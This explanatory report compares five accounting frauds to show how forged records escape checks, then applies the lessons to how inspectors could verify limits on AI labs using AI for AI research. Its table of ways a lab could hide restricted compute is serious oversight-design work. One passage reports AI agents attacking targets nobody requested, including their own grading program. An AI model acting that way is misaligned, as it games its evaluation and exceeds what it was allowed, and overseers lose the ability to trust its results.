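The benefit of confirmations is hard to measure. In its review of academic research, the PCAOB found only limited data on them and reported no figure for how often they detect fraud. Auditors tend to regard a direct reply as some of the most persuasive evidence they can get, but there are signs that fewer people are replying. The board also pointed to SEC cases in which proper confirmations might have exposed a fraud. These cases can't provide a detection rate, because regulators bring them after an audit has failed. There may be no case to count if a bank's reply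 stops a fraud in its first year, or if the prospect of a reply deters someone from attempting one.

In 2007, four years after Parmalat collapsed, the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 505 (Revised and Redrafted)* acknowledged that confirmations "may not always be as reliable as expected". Some people wanted stricter rules for this reason.

The argument about cost is strongest for a company with thousands of small customers, most of whom will ignore a letter, and much weaker for cash, which a company may keep at only a few banks. Satyam's false fixed deposits were supposedly at five banks and Wirecard's missing money at two. Asking each bank directly, and asking again if the answer was unclear, would have cost very little compared with the sums involved.

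## How long each forgery lasted, what ended it, and how much agreement proves

Asking the right bank would have taken little effort, but these companies produced false accounts for years before anybody did so and acted on the answer. The table compares the five frauds. A scheme's survival time runs from the first known falsification to exposure. For a single forgery, it runs from the day the forgery was made or, if that day is unknown, from the balance date it certified. Exposure is when an outsider obtained proof, or when the company or its chairman disclosed the problem.

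| | Equity Funding | ZZZZ Best | Parmalat | Satyam | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known falsification | 1964, or by 1966 | 1985 | 1980s, 1995 or 1997 | 2001 (bank balances) or 2003 (invoices) | 2015 (escrow accounts) |
| Exposure | 30 March 1973 | Early July 1987 | 17 December 2003 | 7 January 2009 | 18 June 2020 |
| Survival time of the scheme | 6 to 9 years | About 2 years | 6 to 9 years, or at least 14 | 5 to 8 years | About 5 years |
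| Key forgery | Confirmation of $24.6m of bonds | Staged job in Sacramento | Bank of America letter | Bank letters for September 2008 | Letters from two Philippine banks |
| Survival time of the key forgery | 3 months at most | 7 months | 9 months | Just over 3 months at most | 3 months |
| Earliest contrary evidence | Pennsylvania Life's sales figures for 1966 | Credit report on Interstate, by December 1986 | Bank of America's ledger, by the end of 2002 | Banks' direct replies, from 2007 | Trustee's denial, 2016 |
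| What prompted the decisive question | A former employee's allegations | A newspaper story about credit cards | A regulator's pressure and missed payments | Nothing, as the chairman confessed | Newspaper reports, then the auditor's doubts |
| Who answered it | The real bank, and policyholders | Morze, one of the forgers | Bank of America | The chairman, then the banks | The two banks |

The evidence for the starting dates varies in quality. Prosecutors proved Equity Funding's date of 1964 at trial, and a regulator found Satyam's dates. Parmalat's dates come from allegations and one manager's testimony, and Wirecard's is only the year the escrow accounts supposedly opened.

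The key forgeries were used for much less time than the schemes lasted. The best-known forgery in each case was in use near the end, when the scheme's collapse cut its use short, so its brief use doesn't show that it was a poor forgery. Forgers can write new documents for each audit, so a long record of clean audits is weak evidence of honesty.

### Records, insiders or a shortage of cash

These companies may have collapsed because an independent record contradicted the forged ones. Or insiders, journalists or a shortage of cash may have brought them down, and the record only proved what people already suspected. Which explanation is right affects how an inspector should divide a limited budget between access to outside records and protection for informants.

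Exposing Equity Funding took both an insider's allegations and evidence from outside the company. Without Secrist's allegations, nobody would have gone to the Chicago bank in March 1973, but two weeks of searching at the company did not confirm them. According to Powell, the shares fell and trading was halted before anyone found evidence, so rumour alone had already done serious harm. The bank's answer and the calls to policyholders then proved the allegations.

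A journalist's reporting and a shortage of cash ended the fraud at ZZZZ Best. The story about credit-card charges frightened off banks and investors, the directors began to ask about the jobs, and Morze told them the truth. There is no sign that anyone got an answer from a building owner or an insurer before then. These events began with an outside record, a credit-card bill showing a charge that Robin Swanson hadn't agreed to, but the charge was for a flower order and not for any of the jobs.

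Parmalat was also running out of cash. Eight days before Bank of America denied having the account, Stefano Tanzi had admitted privately that the money was missing. The company would probably have failed within months even if the bank had never replied. The bank's denial determined when the public found out, and it left the company with no credible explanation to give its lenders.

Satyam is the clearest evidence against crediting records with ending these frauds. The auditors had genuine letters from its banks in their files for more than a year, but the fraud ended only when Raju confessed.

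Wirecard is the best evidence that checking records can end a fraud. Its claimed escrow balance kept growing despite years of published doubts, but the company became insolvent within days of EY's report that the bank confirmations were false. Even so, EY might have accepted those confirmations if the Financial Times and KPMG had not already cast doubt on the business.

An outside record therefore supplied the decisive proof at three of the five companies, and each time somebody already had a reason to doubt the accounts. No routine annual check ended any of these frauds. People suspected Wirecard for years without proof, and at Satyam the proof existed for more than a year without anyone treating it as suspicious. An inspection needs access to the outside record and a rule that forces someone to act when that record disagrees with the one being inspected, because auditors who trusted their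 client explained the disagreement away.

### The last week

Once the real holder had answered a question that the forgers did not control, the company failed quickly.

| Company | Answer from the real holder | Bankruptcy or insolvency | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Funding | 30 March 1973 | 5 April 1973 | 6 days |
| Parmalat | 17 December 2003 | 24 December 2003 | 7 days |
| Wirecard | By 16 June 2020 | 25 June 2020 | At least 9 days |

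For Parmalat and Wirecard, the interval starts with the answer because the date of the question is unknown. Wirecard's starts when EY first told the regulator about the false confirmations. Parmalat's would be 15 days if Bank of America replied on 9 December, the date given in one account.

ZZZZ Best has no such interval because nobody is known to have asked a real holder, and Satyam has none because the auditors' requests went through the company.

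These intervals probably overstate the effect an early answer would have had, because all three companies were already in trouble, with trading halted, a bond repaid late or test transfers overdue. Several years earlier, a company would have been stronger and had more time to explain a denial. Wirecard was in that position in 2016, when its trustee told EY that it was holding no money.

### How other frauds come to light

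Five famous frauds are a poor guide to how frauds usually end. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) is a survey of 2,402 frauds investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Employees gave more than half of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers or anonymous sources.

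The typical fraud in the survey lasted 12 months, and frauds that falsified financial statements lasted a median of 24 months. Only 5% of all the cases lasted more than five years, but at least three of the five schemes here did. Frauds by owners and executives took a median of 23 months to come to light, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. This fits the five cases, in which people at the top could order others to produce the records. Frauds with three or more participants lasted as long as those with one, even though more people could have revealed them.

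Frauds discovered by reconciling accounts had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by tips. This seems to contradict the five cases, but 90% of the frauds studied involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Comparing the cash book with the bank statement works well against an employee who steals cash, because the employee can usually change the cash book but not the bank statement, but it stops working when the same people write both.

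ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had recently handled, and accepted only completed cases with a reasonably certain culprit, so the sample was not random. Most of the investigators worked inside a single organisation, and only 2% were external auditors, so the survey may miss frauds that outsiders found.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers companies closer in size to most of the five. The economists started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed against American companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept companies with assets of at least $750 million and removed weak or dismissed claims, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

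| Who started the exposure | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when shares fall | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Financial analysts make up most of the rest. When the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%.

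An independent record is useful only if someone asks its holder about it. Commercial banks started none of the exposures, although a bank often holds the counterpart record that would show whether a client's record is genuine. Dyck and colleagues cite a suggestion that banks have neither the duty nor the right to disclose their doubts about a client. A bank may not even know what a client has claimed about its account. OCBC, for example, had no obvious reason to compare its ledger with the notes to Wirecard's accounts.

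The study identifies who set events in motion but not what proved the case, so it does not settle whether records or suspicions end frauds. For the energy company Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower. It may also credit a journalist for a story that an employee secretly supplied. The companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the 216 cases may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

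It does offer evidence on why people who could ask often don't. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out another way. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly. But auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Auditors' methods had probably not improved fourfold, so much of the increase must have come from a greater willingness to look.

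### Frauds missing from the sample

All five frauds in this comparison eventually came to light, and so did every case in both larger collections. Dyck and colleagues point out that such samples leave out frauds that are never caught and frauds that are caught before they become public.

The sample leaves out frauds that a bank's reply stopped early, which makes confirmations look less effective than they are. It also leaves out forgers who were never caught, either because their letters convinced everyone or because they replaced the false assets with real ones in time, as Raju hoped to do at Satyam. Their absence makes confirmations look more effective.

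The five cases can therefore show how a particular check fails, but not how often. These frauds also probably lasted longer than average, because invented assets usually grow each year and a small fraud that ends early rarely becomes famous.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate the number of frauds that stay hidden. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after the Enron scandal. About a fifth of large American listed companies had been its clients, and they suddenly faced new auditors and suspicious journalists and investors. The economists counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light afterwards. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, and if those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, then:

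share of frauds normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

In a made-up example, if frauds came to light at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies, the normal detection rate would be one in three. The economists' best estimate from the real data was also about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Their estimates ranged from 29% when they counted frauds that auditors exposed to 52% when they counted cases in which the SEC took action. They concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

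Both assumptions could be wrong. Even intense scrutiny probably missed some frauds at the former Andersen clients, so the true detection rate is probably even lower. The rate would be higher if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients, but Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's were worse.

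At a detection rate of one in three, five detected frauds would imply about ten undetected ones:

5 ÷ (1/3) = 15 frauds in total

The estimate is only illustrative for frauds like Parmalat's and Wirecard's. The economists counted any serious alleged misstatement to investors, such as a failure to disclose price-fixing, and most of these need no forged bank letters. Invented cash that has to grow every year may also be harder to hide permanently. But the estimate is a reason not to assume that every large forgery is eventually discovered.

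### What agreement is worth

Someone who cannot count on a whistleblower has to judge the records themselves, and the most tempting evidence is that they agree. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper about proof in court, measures the strength of agreeing testimony by comparing how probable the combined evidence is under each explanation. For a company's records, the comparison is:

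strength of agreement = chance that all sources agree if the claim is true ÷ chance that they all agree if it is false

Suppose a company claims a bank deposit that doesn't exist. A checker consults k sources, and each would wrongly support the claim with probability q. If the sources are independent, the chance that all of them support it is q multiplied by itself k times, or q^k. With five sources and a 20% chance of error for each:

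0.2^5 = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125

If sources always agree when a claim is true, their agreement favours honesty by 3,125 to 1, which would satisfy almost anyone.

Now suppose there is a probability c that one group controls all five sources and makes them agree. The chance of false agreement becomes:

c + (1 − c) × q^k

With c at 5%, this is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032 = 0.0503

The agreement now favours honesty by only about 20 to 1. The chance of false agreement cannot fall below c, so a hundred more sources of the same kind, whether invoices or an AI lab's computing logs, would leave the figure at 20 to 1. If fraud and honesty seemed equally likely before the check, the chance of fraud would still be nearly 5% after it.

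The values of q, k and c are assumptions, and c is the hardest to choose. It is the chance that one group controls these particular sources if the claim is false, not the share of all companies that control their sources. A manager willing to invent a deposit has a strong reason to control the evidence for it. If c is 50%, five agreeing sources favour honesty by only 2 to 1. The five frauds don't give a better estimate of c, because the forgers controlled most of the evidence in each of them.

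More agreement can make a claim less believable. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which several witnesses all pick the same suspect. Based on experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that in a few biased line-ups, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, whether guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If 1 in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

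Witnesses often fail to recognise a suspect, so a long run of unanimous identifications is more likely to come from a biased line-up than from a fair one. Gunn and colleagues found the same idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn him.

Honest business records also sometimes disagree because of late entries and ordinary mistakes, so the last column of the table assumes that each genuine record matches the claim 90% of the time. All the figures are odds in favour of honesty.

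| Sources that all agree | Independent sources | 5% chance of common control | 5% chance of common control, and honest records match 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 5 | 3,125 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.8 million to 1 | 20 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 30 | Over a trillion to 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

In the last row, perfect agreement among 30 records is slightly more likely if the company is lying than if it is honest. Wirecard's staff said they tolerated differences of up to 5% between their figures and a partner's statement, but the December 2019 data matched to within 0.017%. The close match could have an innocent explanation. For example, both sets of figures may have come from the same computer platform, but then the match compared one source with itself and was not evidence that the payments had happened.

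A checker gains much more from one source that the company cannot control. Suppose the fifth source is certainly outside the group's reach but is still wrong 20% of the time. Even if the group controls the other four, it now also needs luck with the fifth:

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.00032 = 0.0103

The odds in favour of honesty rise from 20:1 to about 97:1. If the fifth source is a bank department that would wrongly confirm a missing deposit only 1% of the time, they rise instead to about 1,900:1. These gains depend on the source being independent, so the checker should spend more effort establishing its independence than collecting a sixth or seventh document.

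The formula also shows how Satyam's auditors could have gone wrong while appearing to weigh all the evidence. Suppose four documents support a deposit, but the bank replies directly that it holds no such deposit. Assume the bank would say this 80% of the time if the deposit didn't exist, and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it did. The denial alone then favours fraud by 80 to 1.

If an auditor treats the four documents as independent, the odds in favour of honesty are 625 to 1, and they are still about 8 to 1 that the deposit exists after the bank denies it. If the auditor allows a 5% chance that the documents are under common control, the initial odds fall to about 19 to 1, and the bank's denial makes them about 4 to 1 against the deposit existing.

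## Which AI lab records have a counterpart held by someone else

The banks could contradict Satyam because they kept their own ledgers of its deposits. Outsiders keep some records of an AI lab too, such as how many chips it bought and how much electricity it used. But outsiders rarely know what the lab used the chips for, which an inspector would have to establish under an agreement restricting automated AI research.

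### No agreement to check yet

As of early December 2026, no law or treaty appears to limit the use of AI systems to do AI research. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the U.S. and Chinese governments would begin talks by November. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. That agreement would not cover AI research, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

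In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the talks with China to prepare ways of verifying such measures. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would set up a division to work out how to verify bans on research.

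The nearest thing to a working limit is a rule that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced for itself on 30 November. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also proposed a law requiring leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. An Axios article, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject.

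Suppose Congress passes a law that makes labs wait 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. A lab finishes training a model on 1 March, and an inspector arrives in June to find out whether the lab used it for that purpose before 30 May.

### What the inspector could ask for

A lab runs its work as jobs, which are programs that scheduling software assigns to particular chips. The most important chips are accelerators, designed for AI calculations. The inspector could ask for records of the jobs, the equipment they ran on and the people who started them.

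| Record | Who writes it, and who can edit it | Who else holds a counterpart | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job schedules | The lab's software, which its administrators control | Nobody, if the lab owns the data centre. A cloud company knows which machines it rented out | When each job supposedly ran, and on how many chips | What the job was for |
| Accelerator usage | Monitoring software, which administrators can change | The data centre's operator, in part, if it is another company | How busy the chips were | Which project kept them busy |
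| Experiment results | Researchers and AI agents, who can edit or delete them | Usually nobody | What the lab says it learned | Experiments whose results nobody kept |
| Code history | Engineers and AI agents. Administrators can rewrite it | A hosting company, if the lab uses one | What changed, and supposedly when | Code that the lab keeps elsewhere |
| Model files | The training job. The lab can copy, rename or delete them | Cloud platforms or evaluators that received a copy | What the model can do | How the lab made it, or whether there is another |
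| Electricity | The utility's meter. The lab can alter only its copy of the bill | The utility | Total consumption | What the chips were doing |
| Cloud bills | The cloud company. The lab can alter its copy | The cloud company, and the bank that made the payment | How much computing the lab rented | What ran on it, or whether there was a second supplier |
| Hardware purchases | The lab's buyers and the supplier. The lab can alter its copies | The chip seller, the carrier and customs | How many chips the lab bought | Where they are now, or whether it borrowed others |
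| Staff accounts | The lab's personnel and IT departments, which can edit them | Employees and the tax office | Who worked there and could log in | What they did, or what an AI agent did with their login |

Most outside counterparts record a quantity, such as chips delivered, electricity used or money paid. The inspector in the example needs to know whether a particular model worked on its successor. The job schedule, experiment results and code might show this, but if the lab runs its own data centre and hosts its own code, nobody else has a copy.

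The best evidence would be the instructions people gave the new model and the text it produced. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 possible checks, suggests running automated classifiers over this text to find restricted research. Many AI companies already use such classifiers to detect other prohibited uses. Scher expects that extending them to AI research would be easy, but that proving to an outsider that they cover all the text would be hard. Another company would hold a counterpart record if the lab did its research with that company's model, but not if the lab used its own newest model.

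Unlike most of the other records, code history is stored in a way that makes rewriting detectable. In common version-control systems, each saved change carries a fingerprint calculated from that change and everything before it, so rewriting an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Only someone who already has one of the original fingerprints would notice, so the inspector would have to start collecting them before any dispute arose. Scher mentions a similar idea, a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's code that auditors could examine later. Either method would stop the lab from secretly changing its history, but the lab could still write a false description on the first day or keep the restricted code on another machine.

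AI agents also write some of these records, and a lab's managers may not know when one is false. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the program that graded their performance. An honest manager could hand an inspector results that such agents had altered.

### Hidden work leaves no creditor

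The companies in the five frauds mostly recorded things that didn't exist. A lab breaking the 90-day rule would instead leave the restricted job off its list or mislabel it. An existence test on the listed jobs might find nothing wrong, because all of them had run.

Parmalat's undisclosed bonds are a closer parallel to a hidden computing job, but the bondholders expected to be paid, whereas nobody outside the lab is waiting for the job's result. The job still uses chip time, and an outsider can measure how much chip time the lab had.

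Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting that relies on this. The lab keeps a register of what its chips did. A verifier checks the register, partly by rerunning some of the jobs. The lab then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation, a chip-hour being one chip working for one hour. In its simplest form:

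total chip-hours = permitted work + idle time + unexplained hours

Suppose that an outside count gives a lab 100 chip-hours. It spends 70 on permitted work and 20 on restricted work, and leaves the chips idle for 10. It has several ways to report this:

| What the lab does with the 20 hours | Reported permitted work | Reported idle time | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 70 | 10 | The total is 20 hours short |
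| Reports them as idle time | 70 | 30 | The chips used too much electricity |
| Invents permitted jobs | 90 | 10 | The lab cannot produce a job that reruns correctly |
| Exaggerates how long real jobs took | 90 | 10 | The rerun finishes too soon |
| Lists permitted jobs twice | 90 | 10 | The same code and data appear in two entries |
| Gives the restricted jobs a permitted label | 90 | 10 | Somebody reads the code or the model's output |

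Without the outside count, the lab could report 80 hours and leave out the other 20. The count means it has to account for those 20, and most ways of doing so put something false on the list, which an existence test can catch. The test would not need a large random sample, because more than a fifth of the reported permitted hours would be false, but it would need to keep the lab from seeing the sample in advance, the way Equity Funding's staff did.

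The relabelled job in the sixth row is much harder to catch. It ran for the stated time on the stated chips, and a rerun gives the same result. Only its description is false, so the inspector, or a program the inspector trusts, has to read the code and decide what it was for.

Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and even an honest lab might find it difficult to decide what qualifies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt and which counts as capabilities work. A ban on every use of the new model for 14 days would be far easier to check, since any record of the model running would show a violation, but it would also stop the safety research that the wait is supposed to make time for.

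A limit based on a measurement avoids some of these judgments. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports Jakub Pachocki's suggestion that developers agree not to exceed certain thresholds until they can better understand and monitor their models. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An evaluator with access to the model could run the test without asking what the lab intended. But the lab could hand over an older model and withhold a stronger one, so the evaluator would still need a completeness test.

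### Rerunning a job

Rerunning a job tests whether a lab's record of it is real, much as asking Wirecard to move its money tests whether the money exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the research problems that remain unsolved. The lab will not want to put its code and models on an outsider's computers, and the inspector has no reason to trust computers that belong to the lab. They need a separate cluster that both have helped to secure, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

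AI programs can also give slightly different results on each run, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. A lab may design code and data to pass a partial rerun, much as ZZZZ Best prepared a building for a tour. To detect exaggerated running times, the inspector needs a good estimate of how efficiently the lab's chips could have done the work. Labs run jobs inefficiently for ordinary reasons, so a dishonest lab has a plausible excuse for a long running time.

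Baker and colleagues also discuss how to account for operations that a lab performs more than once. A lab may repeat a calculation for a legitimate reason, such as a machine failure. But it could also copy entries in its register, as Equity Funding copied loans, and an inspector who checked any copy would find a genuine job.

### Experiments on eight chips

Compute accounting is best at detecting large violations. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. A big training run needs that much, but a research experiment may not. Scher cites an estimate that developers found about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator. If a lab has 100,000 chips and the accounting is accurate to 1%, the error is equivalent to 1,000 chips.

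The same is true of an AI system that reads results and plans the next experiment, since running a finished model takes relatively few chips. Compute accounting could therefore show that a lab had not secretly trained a large model, but it probably could not show that the lab had kept its newest model out of research for 90 days.

A small hidden project would have some difficulty using what it learned. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need large clusters to find out which are worth keeping. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code on known clusters for methods nobody has used before. An unfamiliar method would be a sign of research missing from the records, and inspectors could ask the lab which experiments led to it. They could also test new models for improvements that the declared work doesn't explain. That evidence is weaker,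 partly because it is hard to predict how much a given amount of work should improve a model.

All of this assumes that the inspector knows where the chips are. A lab with an undeclared data centre is like a company with a bank account that it has never mentioned to its auditor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and concluded that hidden chips would be the first problem to become unmanageable as the amount of computing needed for a violation fell. They report figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world:

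| What Epoch AI could establish | Chips |
|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, but not to particular companies | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown ones | 3.36 million |
| Located in a particular data centre | about 3 million, or 15% |

The first three rows make up the total, and the located chips overlap with them. Epoch AI was looking only for large data centres that it could verify from public sources, so governments could find more. But satellites can reliably detect only sites of about 10 megawatts or more. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 10,000 H100s, 1,250 times as many as the eight in Scher's example.

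### Who owns the meter

A lab that owns its data centre controls the scheduler, the usage monitor and the sensors in the building. An inspector learns little from matching records from these sources, however many there are, because the lab could have falsified them all. The inspector would learn more from one meter that the lab can't tamper with than from another year of the lab's logs.

The most obvious outside check on a lab's computing records is the electric utility's meter readings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that an inspector could use the electricity reaching a data centre to estimate roughly how many calculations it performed. Economists have used a similar comparison to question China's official growth figures, which seemed too high for the amount of energy the country consumed. An estimate based on electricity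 may be too rough to detect small violations. It also leaves out any power that doesn't pass through the utility's meter, and the paper lists building a data centre inside a power plant as one way to evade the check. An inspector who finds generators on the site should ask the fuel supplier for its delivery records.

Cloud companies are independent of some labs but not of others. Google develops AI models and rents out computing, so a Google bill to Google's own researchers would be no better as evidence than Wirecard's statements from Wirecard Bank. A cloud company that has invested in a lab is still a separate business with its own records, but it has a reason to protect the lab.

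A source's independence also depends on who is being inspected. If an American regulator checks a private lab, the local utility and the customs service normally have no reason to lie for the lab. Under a treaty, the inspected party may be a government, which can tell a state-owned utility what to report and can change customs and tax records. The inspector would then need its own meters, or intelligence that the government did not supply.

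A record kept in another country is harder for a government to change. Almost all advanced AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, only three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this supply chain is concentrated enough for inspectors to follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors could then compare the factory's deliveries with the chips they count on site. The advantage shrinks if a country makes its own chips, because the seller then answers to the same government as the buyer. According to TechRadar, the American treasury secretary told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own supply chain.

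### Which checks are ready

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, and thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. In 2026, Scher still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that needed significant development.

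| Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels and staff interviews | Could start now | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Could start now with physical access | Misses undeclared sites |
| Requests for records | Chemical-weapons inspectors already use them | Weaker evidence than resident auditors can gather |
| Resident auditors | American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 | They may still depend on the lab's own systems |
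| Estimates from electricity use | Need research to become precise | May detect only large violations |
| Automated code review | Tools exist, mostly for finding bugs | The lab may withhold code or fool the reviewing program |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Needs a cluster that both sides trust | The lab may design jobs to deceive a partial rerun |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Need design and testing | The strongest versions require new hardware |
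| Security features inside chips | Simple versions are common | They may not withstand a well-resourced state |

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would send inspectors to the site, but only three would have them rerun declared jobs. Inspectors can count chips and interview staff, but they can't tell whether a job is permitted by watching the chip run it.

Scher includes an inexpensive measure that resembles the signed statements executives make about their company's accounts. Five or more employees from different parts of a lab would sign a declaration that they knew of no restricted research. This might deter a manager tempted to bend the rules, because one of them could refuse to sign. But Scher thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent violator, who could choose the signatories or hide the research from them.

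Wasil and colleagues argue that combining methods can make up for the weaknesses of each. Baker and colleagues similarly describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, three using technology and three using people. The technological layers seem fairly independent of the others, since a chip's power use doesn't depend on what employees are willing to say. But the layers that use people may fail together. If only four people know about a restricted project and all are loyal, neither whistleblower channels nor interviews will reveal it.

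Automation makes this problem worse. Most AI research used to need skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people could reveal a secret project. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only the chips. The Equity Funding fraud ended because a former employee spoke up, and a lab whose AI agents do the restricted work may have very few employees who could do the same.

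### Outside scrutiny of labs in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
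- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord creates no legal requirements and does not limit research. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't name a common auditor or a standard method of testing. The White House met the companies on 3 December and announced dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by then.

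An auditor under the accord will examine whether a lab's controls work as intended. This could reveal honest mistakes but is a weak check on the managers who run those controls. Each company also hires its own auditor, and an auditor who exposes a client risks losing that client. None of the four layers requires the auditor to compare a lab's records with a supplier's. Such a comparison could have been useful, because Nvidia, which also signed, sells most of the accelerators that the other signatories use and knows how many it has delivered.

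Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab, could do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to accepting them in September. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball). An outsider who reads only those pages can't test whether they are complete.

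In November Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators and give them access close to an employee's, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such an evaluator could look through the job schedule without telling the lab which entries it was checking, as the auditors at Equity Funding should have done with the loans. The evaluator would still be reading the lab's own records, and could see only the systems the lab had disclosed.

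According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that rules like Amodei's impose fixed costs that large labs can absorb but small companies cannot. This is a reasonable worry about placing evaluators in every company, but it applies less to asking a chip seller or a utility for figures it already keeps.

Anthropic's announcements show how little an outsider can currently check. On 30 November it said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. In October, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote both statements, so their agreement adds little evidence. The filing is still better evidence than the November statement,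 because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check from outside. Electricity and cloud bills would look the same whether the new model spent those two weeks on permitted safety research or on designing its successor. An evaluator would need a log, taken directly from Anthropic's systems, of every job that loaded the model's files, along with each job's instructions and output. To check whether the log was complete, the evaluator would also need to know how many chips Anthropic had and what the chips not running those jobs were doing.

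## A worked check of an AI lab's computing records

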